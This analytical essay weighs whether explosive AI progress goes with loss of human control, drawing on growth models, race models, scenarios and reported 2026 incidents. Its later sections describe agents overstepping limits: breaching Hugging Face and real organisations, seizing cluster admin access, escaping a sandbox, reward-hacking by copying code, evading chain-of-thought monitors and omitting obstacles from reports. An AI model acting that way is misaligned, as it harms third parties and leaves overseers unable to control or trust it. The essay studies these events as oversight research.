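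She imagines the head of research at such a company reading an AI-written report on the next model. Another report arrives almost as soon as the head of research finishes this one, and later reports arrive well before the reader has finished the previous one. According to the AI's summary, two years of work takes two weeks. The head of research can still refuse permission for the next step but depends on the AI to explain what that step is.

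Strictly speaking, Piper describes a plan for delegated autonomy, since people could still stop the work. But her example shows how delegation could turn into loss of control without anyone giving up formal authority. If the AI writes all the information people use to decide when to stop, a misaligned AI could influence that decision. People would need independent evidence, such as tests they designed themselves or audits by outsiders with access to the systems.

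Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that can autonomously design and develop its own successor is not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready. The direction of AI companies' spending supports Piper's argument, though. She reports that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. If automation grows at close to that rate, oversight methods will have to improve very quickly just to cover the same proportion of the work.

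### Whether safety work can keep up

AI could also speed up the work that keeps it under control. AI systems have already outperformed human experts on one safety problem, how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger AI (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, April 2026). If AI can make progress on such problems, a faster research loop could improve oversight too.

How much it helps to speed up safety research with AI depends on how much AI also speeds up capability research. If AI makes both ten times as fast, the same amount of safety work gets done for each step in capability. If it makes safety research only three times as fast, less than a third as much gets done for each step. Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes a speaker who says the danger point comes when AI will take less time to escape control than people will take to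 solve the control problem. He says that most of the people he talks to think we have passed it. That is only an impression from private conversations, but he is right to compare the two times.

Safety research may fall behind because some of its results are hard to measure. Chan and colleagues think AI research is relatively easy to automate because much of it is digital and has clear measures of success. Some safety problems share those features, and AI may solve them quickly. It is harder to measure whether a model has the aims its developers intended, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. AI could produce many promising solutions to that problem, but people would then have another backlog to review.

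Defence against harmful uses of AI is similarly uneven. Chan and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity to be able to work at the speed of AI, although slow decisions inside organisations could still delay defenders. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Society would also be more exposed if AI could help design a virus before developers had adequate safeguards against misuse.

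A fast rise in AI ability might also be less general than the argument from speed assumes. Chan and colleagues say that AI could far surpass people in mathematics or cybersecurity long before it does in most other fields. Society could then learn from systems that were extremely capable in only a few fields. They also say that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects of superhuman AI on the rest of the world. Uneven progress and these delays would both make society less likely to lose control all at once. They would offer less protection inside an AI company, where the relevant skills are the ones that AI is learning fastest.

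### Losing control without an explosion

People could also lose control while AI improves at an ordinary pace. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any sudden jump in capability and without AI systems coordinating to take power.

They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work and money. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and businesses need employees and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. An economy that depends so heavily on people has to keep many of them alive, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate.

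Firms and states would depend less on people if AI did the same work better or more cheaply. Firms that kept strict human oversight could lose business to firms that gave AI more authority. As wages fell, people would have less to spend, so firms would have less reason to produce what people wanted. A state that raised most of its taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to resist, since wealthy AI-run businesses could influence the politics and culture through which people might otherwise protect their economic power.

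Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people might be richer than today, through benefits or ownership of capital, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the more extreme one, AI competes with people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Both could happen even if AI systems do exactly what their owners ask, so aligning individual systems would not prevent them.

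Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if human control declines slowly enough for people to notice and respond, they may be unable to stop it if every firm or country that holds back loses out to one that doesn't. This is plausible for firms in a competitive market, but governments have often restricted profitable activities, and they could protect human authority before they came to depend on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* is more convincing about how control could be lost than about why people would fail to prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crisis or a political backlash could change the outcome.

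Speed is also part of the problem on the gradual route. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to develop faster than regulators can adapt, even without an explosion. Slower progress would give regulators more time, just as it would give a company time to train more reviewers. But it would not remove the incentive to replace people once AI became cheaper than human labour, even if that took 30 years.

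## Whether people who keep control would hold progress back

People who control AI can choose to slow it down. A legislature can limit training runs, a company can wait for a safety test, and customers can refuse to buy what AI makes. People who have lost control can't do any of these things. Loss of control would then be more common among the futures with the fastest progress than among futures in general, even if it doesn't make AI better at research.

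This selection argument depends on how often people who keep control would refuse explosive progress. Suppose AI becomes able to do all AI research in 100 equally likely futures, and people have already lost control in 30 of them. Suppose explosive progress is technically possible in 60% of each kind, or 18 uncontrolled futures and 42 controlled ones, and that it happens in all 18 of those uncontrolled futures.

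| How often people in control refuse | Controlled explosions | Uncontrolled explosions | Uncontrolled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42 | 18 | 30% |
| 1 time in 10 | About 38 | 18 | 32% |
| Half the time | 21 | 18 | 46% |
| 9 times in 10 | About 4 | 18 | 81% |

If people who keep control rarely refuse explosive progress, loss of control is hardly more likely in an explosion than in other futures, but if they nearly always refuse it, most explosions are uncontrolled. The example also assumes that an AI outside human control never holds progress back for its own reasons.

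### Law, caution and taste

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered whether AI that can replace human workers would make the world economy grow by at least 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual rate. Three of the nine objections they examined involve human choices. They thought it unlikely that regulation or the difficulty of aligning AI would prevent such growth, and very unlikely that a preference for human-made goods would.

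Regulators have one clear advantage because the largest training runs need too much hardware to hide easily. But better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed. Two estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, both from computer vision, suggest that it halves every nine months or every 16 months. At those rates, a legal limit on compute would have to be tightened by a factor of about 180 to 10,000 over ten years to keep blocking the same capability, and enforcing it would take more and more surveillance.

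Erdil and Besiroglu also point to England's attempts to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. The law banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled workers, machines and blueprints out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has had a real effect but has not stopped proliferation.

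This is good evidence that it would be hard to hold growth at ordinary rates for decades by law. But the selection argument only requires controlled futures to be slower on average, and a delay of a few years would be enough for that. A government that tolerated 30% growth might still stop a company from doing a decade of AI research in a year. However, many laws would slow the economy without slowing AI research. For example, a rule that hospitals must keep human doctors would have little effect on an AI laboratory.

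Companies can also be cautious out of self-interest. Erdil and Besiroglu note that companies gain little from deploying AI that doesn't reliably do what they want, and that companies might deliberately leave important decisions to people. Self-interest gives companies a reason to hold back visibly unreliable AI, but not misaligned AI that seems obedient.

Of the limits on growth that Erdil and Besiroglu analyze, a preference for human workers matters least. If people insist on human workers for a quarter of all tasks, and other goods are poor substitutes for what those workers produce, automating everything else still raises output about eightfold. Growing that much takes about eight years at 30% a year, so even a strong preference for human work would leave room for years of explosive growth. They add that if AI systems could own property and buy things, the systems' preferences would count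 too, and might not include any demand for human work.

### Growth after an AI takeover

The simplest growth model in the same paper gives a reason to expect faster growth once people can't refuse. It leaves out technological progress, so the economy grows only by investing part of its output in more machines and AI workers. If the hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost $15,000, growth reaches 30% a year when the economy invests about a fifth of its output. Because growth in the model is proportional to investment, an AI that reinvested everything would expand five times as fast, and its economy would double in less than six months instead of a little over two years. People could close part of the gap by saving more, since some East Asian economies have saved 40% of their output.

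Whether an AI would reinvest everything depends on its aims. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, a misaligned system called Agent-5 prioritises reliability over speed. It would lose almost nothing by starting to colonise space a few years late, whereas people might be able to stop it if it acted too early. Its predecessor, Agent-4, deliberately underperforms on research that would lead to its own replacement. An AI that people can't correct may therefore slow progress while it secures its position.

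Agent-5 also benefits from human help. Investors put trillions of dollars into its factories, governments waive regulations, and displaced workers move to work in them for high salaries. By the end of 2028, the factories produce a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, but it grows faster by trading with the human economy. An AI that got rid of people early would lose that trade.

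A completed takeover would remove these reasons for patience, and growth might then become much faster than people would have allowed. Because this growth would come after people had lost control, the fastest futures could be mostly uncontrolled ones even if fast progress does not make a takeover more likely.

### How much danger people would accept

The economist Charles Jones, whose equation underlies many of the growth models discussed earlier, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much danger people should accept in return for growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of human extinction. People should stop using it when

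v(c) = g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ (delta) is the yearly extinction risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Here g/δ is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. People therefore use the AI until they are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises by 4 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction has reached 33%.

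Jones measures risk aversion with γ (gamma), which is 1 for log utility. At γ = 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however much people consume, and v equals 7c − 1 if today's consumption is 1. People stop using the AI when v reaches 10, which happens once consumption has risen by 57%. This takes four and a half years, by which time they have accepted a 4% risk. At γ = 3 they stop after less than two and a half years, at a risk of about 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and none of these societies should use the AI at all. Jones describes his risk figures as "completely made up", so the comparison between societies is more informative than any single number.

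His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction. People either keep 2% growth or adopt AI and take that risk. The table shows the highest risk they should accept, depending on how much AI would benefit them.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
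| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The first two columns support the selection argument. At γ = 2, replacing 10% growth with unlimited consumption justifies only about two extra percentage points of risk. People with these preferences might welcome AI but would have little reason to accept much more risk for the fastest progress. Societies close to log utility would accept far more risk, though Jones finds their willingness to gamble almost everything unappealing.

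The last column complicates this because slower progress also means more people die. Suppose AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Each year of delay would then add 0.5 percentage points to everyone's chance of dying. If we ignore consumption and future generations, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the extinction risk by more than about half a percentage point. Jones suggests waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. People in control might therefore delay for some years and then go ahead quickly.

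Extinction is also a narrower outcome than loss of control. Jones imagines one decision-maker who weighs everyone's interests and can stop the AI, but no company or government with rivals is in that position.

### Fast progress under human control

People who keep control of AI can speed up progress as well as slow it down. They may speed it up to get medical advances sooner, become richer or overtake a rival.

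MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They argue that the outcome depends on more than whether developers align AI. AI may take over if alignment fails, but even if it succeeds, people still have to deal with new weapons, decide what rights digital beings should have, divide up resources in space and prevent a small group from seizing power. Some of these problems would arrive before an aligned superintelligence existed to help with them.

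To show why speed would be hazardous even then, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In this scenario, the United States drops the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people and institutions wouldn't speed up by the same factor, and compare the effect to everyone being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

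The danger that a small group could seize power also complicates the selection argument. Progress is slower when more people can say no to it, and an obedient AI could reduce their number just as a disobedient one could. If one government or company directs a superhuman AI, people have not lost control in the sense used here, but very few of them can refuse anything. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could undermine checks between states, between companies and within governments, because those checks work only while no one can vastly out-think everyone else. The fastest futures might therefore include many with a few people firmly in control.

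### How a race could cause both

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so each unit of safety lowers it by one unit, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

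Teams also differ from a single cautious decision-maker because they care who wins. The model represents this as enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount x, three things matter:

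- Its chance of winning rises by x/μ.
- Winning instead of a rival is worth e × s, so the expected gain is x × e × s/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, so the extra risk of disaster costs it x/n.

The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e × n), with s capped at 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Keeping μ at 1 and changing the other values in the paper's formulas gives the following risks.

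| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Rivalry increases the danger in every column. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, capped at full safety.

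Race pressure can therefore produce both speed and disaster. When the two teams know nothing about capability, the better team's capability averages two-thirds. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams choose full safety, and the winner's score averages minus one-third. Raising enmity to 1 halves their safety, which raises the average winning score to plus one-sixth and the risk of disaster from zero to 50%. If a higher score means reaching powerful AI sooner, AI arrives both earlier and in a more dangerous form. Rivalry caused both effects by leading the teams to cut safety. The disaster can't have caused the speed, because it comes after the race, and the speed didn't cause the disaster, because risk in the model depends only on safety.

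In the model, a rule that slowed every team equally would lower all their scores by the same amount, so no team would have a reason to choose more safety. Requiring a minimum level of safety would make AI both slower and less dangerous. In reality, slowing every team would also give safety researchers more time, which the model leaves out.

The model also assumes that there is a single contest with one winner and that safety work never makes a product better. Companies whose customers want reliable AI would feel less pressure to cut safety work. But speed may itself increase rivalry. Chan and colleagues point out that if an explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, rivals might threaten or take action in advance. Speed, rivalry and loss of control could then reinforce one another, even if rivalry came first.

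### Two endings and a plan

*AI 2027* tells a detailed story of this kind of race, with two endings. In both, progress is explosive before anyone decides whether to slow down. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has AI that can do the work of the best human programmers in March 2027. By September, 300,000 copies of the company's AI Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and people at the company can barely follow the work. The leading Chinese company was two months behind in August.

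In the race ending, the people in charge could have stopped but chose speed, and they lost control afterwards. OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027, nine months after the programming milestone. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the company's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. That December is probably the last month when people could still have kept control of their future, and the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

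The slowdown ending begins when OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The company locks the memory that Agent-4's half a million copies share, so they have to message one another in English, which weaker AI models can read. This safety measure makes it harder for the copies to coordinate. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, multiplying its alignment expertise by five. It eventually discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026).

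If each week brings what used to be a year of progress, pausing for a month means giving up more than four years' worth. A company with a two-month lead might accept that. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors only one month behind, which would make the same pause much harder to justify.

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments act earlier, and decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was an attempt at prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for an international agreement and a "verified slowdown", with development spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

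People could slow AI research this much and still have explosive economic growth. A reader's comment under the announcement quotes a footnote in which the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite severe limits on AI progress and robot production. That is roughly 70% a year, more than twice the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

In a separate comment, a reader questions the plan's political assumptions. The plan depends on political leaders accepting by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy has to involve China. The reader argues that leaders who believed this would probably take over the AI companies instead of leaving superintelligence in private hands.

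These scenarios show that their combinations of speed and control are coherent and that people could reach them through plausible decisions, but they don't show how likely any scenario is. If a scenario requires ten separate steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The same organisation wrote all three scenarios, so they aren't independent evidence for one another.

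### Restraint in 2026

The behaviour of companies and governments in 2026 gives some indication of how readily people give up faster AI progress. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This policy closely matches the race model, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead.

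By September, concern had grown inside the industry. Besides the open letter from 1,224 employees, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

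A company can let evaluators in without falling far behind, but it can't set the industry's pace alone. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, soon suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although ETV Bharat reports that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. According to the race model, evaluators who revealed how close the companies were to one another could intensify the race. Evaluators could also make it possible to verify an agreement to slow down, though that would matter more if the companies reached one.

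The American government has refused to impose such an agreement. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News and the Associated Press reported in September. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. Neither agreement is close to the verified slowdown that *AI 2040* recommends.

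So apart from pauses after incidents, the people in charge have mostly chosen measures that slow them only a little. If they keep doing this, the selection effect would be weak, closer to the first table's row where people refuse one time in ten than to the row where they refuse half the time. But they have not yet had to decide about anything like a tenfold acceleration, and Erdil and Besiroglu thought that large, visible AI failures might frighten governments into acting.

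## What agents acting outside their instructions did to the pace of AI in 2026

In 2026, AI companies stopped or delayed work several times because their own systems had acted outside their instructions. These events offer a small test of whether such behaviour speeds up AI progress. If it does, some incidents should have left AI more capable than the authorised work alone would have. If developers stop work in response, the incidents should instead have slowed progress, at least in the companies where they happened.

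### The main incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a test that OpenAI was running on its agents in July. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had authorised each agent to attack only its practice target, without internet access, and had left off many of the safeguards that protect its public models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on these.

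Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave one another messages. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

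Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. It did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

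At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, with some of the break-ins happening as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests were supposed to be contained, but Anthropic had set them up wrongly. The models did roughly the kind of work they had been given, but against targets nobody had authorised. This is therefore weaker evidence of a tendency to ignore limits than the Hugging Face attack, in which some agents noted that they were probably out of scope and carried on.

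On 20 September, an OpenAI research model escaped from a training run that was meant to have no internet access. The Press Trust of India (2026) reports that it got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI had tightened its security after July, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were not enough.

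Five days later, OpenAI said it was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching American government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, agents posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. In another, they found access keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that the evaluation group Transluce saw agents, apparently from OpenAI, try and fail to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that detail.

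### What the companies stopped

The companies' responses mostly affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Agents get much of their practice with software tools during this stage, so they can also learn to misuse them there.

| When | What stopped | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | A computing service that OpenAI used for training | Some training resumed under tighter controls |
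| Two weeks in the summer | OpenAI's RL training of its latest models intended for release | Resumed |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Restarted |
| Several weeks in the summer | Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Anthropic released more capable models in the autumn |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | Resumed without internet access |
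| Late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the July shutdown, which OpenAI ordered on the day it connected its agents with Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It ran smaller experiments while the largest run waited, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) dates the restart to 28 August. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), and said it had also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside organisations.

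The incidents explain only part of this delay. OpenAI was also strengthening its safeguards because of what its forthcoming Astra model could do, and that work would probably have taken some time even without the Hugging Face incident. The cause of the September pause is clearer. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report ties the pause to the escape five days before the announcement.

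During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that their findings led to software patches and tighter network restrictions. The skills that had caused the pause therefore also helped to end it. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the exercise also benefited people outside OpenAI.

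The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI now bars internet access during the training of its most advanced models and requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in RL training or evaluation. Even now that training has resumed, these measures use computing power and staff time that could have gone into improving models, though OpenAI has not said how much.

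OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after that decision, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks beyond the planned October release for an upgrade. Research inside OpenAI may have slowed less, since the company could keep using its unreleased models whenever its own rules allowed.

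### Whether any unauthorised action made AI more capable

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report an unauthorised action that made a model more capable. The Hugging Face attack did not help the agents with the test they were trying to pass. Within hours, many had worked out how to produce the hidden codes. They kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check whether an agent had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

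Wijk and colleagues describe agents that divided up the work, shared tools and sometimes ruined their own chances on a task to gather information for the others. Together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. This cooperation might have sped up AI research if the agents had been working on training methods instead of a scorer.

But a developer can get the same benefit by letting agents cooperate. OpenAI already trains and sells systems in which agents delegate work to one another, and suspects that this training taught the isolated agents to cooperate. Anthropic says that its model Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to write a working operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. An engineer had assigned them the job, and there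 were about as many of them as there were agents using the message board.

The agents also gained access that might have let them change AI development directly. Between 13 and 19 July, they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Such access would be very useful to a misaligned AI that wanted to improve itself or corrupt its successor. OpenAI does not report that the agents used it to train or alter any model. The company's account is the only source for this, because Wijk and colleagues' remit did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

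The closest case to a gain in capability comes from a different test, in which OpenAI asked a new model to find ways to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model devised a better schedule for adjusting how fast the small model learns, which is a real but narrow contribution to AI research. OpenAI also cites this test as an example of the model looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated computer it was supposed to stay on.

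OpenAI had asked for the improvement, so it counts as authorised work, although the system that produced it also broke the rules. OpenAI attributes the rule-breaking to persistence, saying that this model often kept trying when it met an obstacle, whereas earlier models stopped. Persistence also helps with research, so a developer who trained it out completely might get a model that was easier to contain but worse at hard problems. Persistence is a more plausible link between capability and unauthorised action than the idea that escaping makes a model smarter.

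Unauthorised action can also make training less effective. In one case, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a software package. The agent instead found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Rewarding this behaviour reinforces copying and teaches the model little about how to write the software. OpenAI found that this kind of complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. On 4 July, the agents' activity also overloaded and took down an internal service that OpenAI's agents used to install software.

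The direct effect of these incidents was to delay progress. Because of them, OpenAI may have learned sooner how to contain its agents, which could let it proceed faster later. That benefit depended on people discovering what had happened and still being able to correct it.

### Whether the delay shows in the pace of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no slowdown. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 when Epoch first rated it in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166. The index rose by about 15 or 16 points a year, depending on the score used, slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the best models since September 2024.

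This is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI was already worried about Astra's abilities in August, which means that much of the model's development must have come before the pauses. The index is also too coarse to detect a few lost weeks. If OpenAI had made no progress at all from 20 July to 28 August and during the 11-day pause in September, it would have lost 50 days, or about two points at 15 points a year. The real loss was almost certainly smaller, since OpenAI says the summer pause "did not halt all research". Epoch's two scores for Astra already differ by one point.

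An overall score can also hide differences between skills. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. Software engineering is closer to the work that would drive recursive self-improvement. Even the best scores may overstate how useful a model is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

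The autumn models are better evidence of what followed the pauses, and they make it hard to argue that the pauses stopped progress for long. On FrontierSWE v2, a test of coding by agents, Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%. Anthropic went from nine points behind OpenAI's released model to four points ahead while OpenAI was holding back an update. Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it says beats the most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. The companies chose these benchmarks, and the results can't show what either company would have achieved without a pause.

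They also show why a pause at one company does little to slow the industry. Anthropic kept completing training runs between July and October, so even its own summer pause did not halt model development. A customer who wanted a better model in October could go to another company. OpenAI bore most of the cost of its own caution, and the race model predicts that companies in this situation will be less cautious next time.

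OpenAI's delay did not clearly produce a safer model either. According to the company's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. If GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority, the extra weeks may have fixed that, but they did not put control ahead of capability.

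### More capable models and more incidents

Incidents and capability can rise together even when incidents cause delays. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated network with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. Astra, the newer model, carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

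Part of this difference may come from ability. The figures count only completed attacks and leave out a weaker model's failed attempts, so the gap does not necessarily mean that Astra was four times as willing to attack. This distinction matters less to anyone running the model, because a successful attack does damage either way.

Comparing models by date would therefore show that the more capable ones took more unauthorised action. General improvements in skill and persistence can raise both capability and the number of incidents, so we should expect this correlation even if every incident slowed progress. The correlation does not by itself show that one caused the other. The pauses suggest that incidents do slow progress, since each serious one sets the developer back by days or weeks.

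The simulated rates do not describe the public version of Astra. In tests after July, OpenAI found that the system prompt and other software around its public ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If safeguards cut Astra's 29.2% by the same factor, which nobody has shown, about 0.3% of runs would still include an attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its July experiments, so at that scale it could still see dozens of attacks or more, even though each agent would rarely make one.

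### Whether developers will notice in time

A developer can pause only after it notices a problem. An agent first used the improvised message system on 12 May, and within two weeks an OpenAI team had seen the messages and forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what that team had seen. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The alert came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after OpenAI first saw the internet access.

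OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The monitors existed in July, but OpenAI was not running them on these evaluations. For the most serious alerts, its staff must now pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. At the average rate of the July attack, agents would exchange about 280 messages and files in that time, so OpenAI's long-term aim is for severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

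The company seems to have reacted much faster in September. Eleven days before 1 October was 20 September, the day of the escape. But TechSpot reports that a kill switch failed, so the response was not fully reliable.

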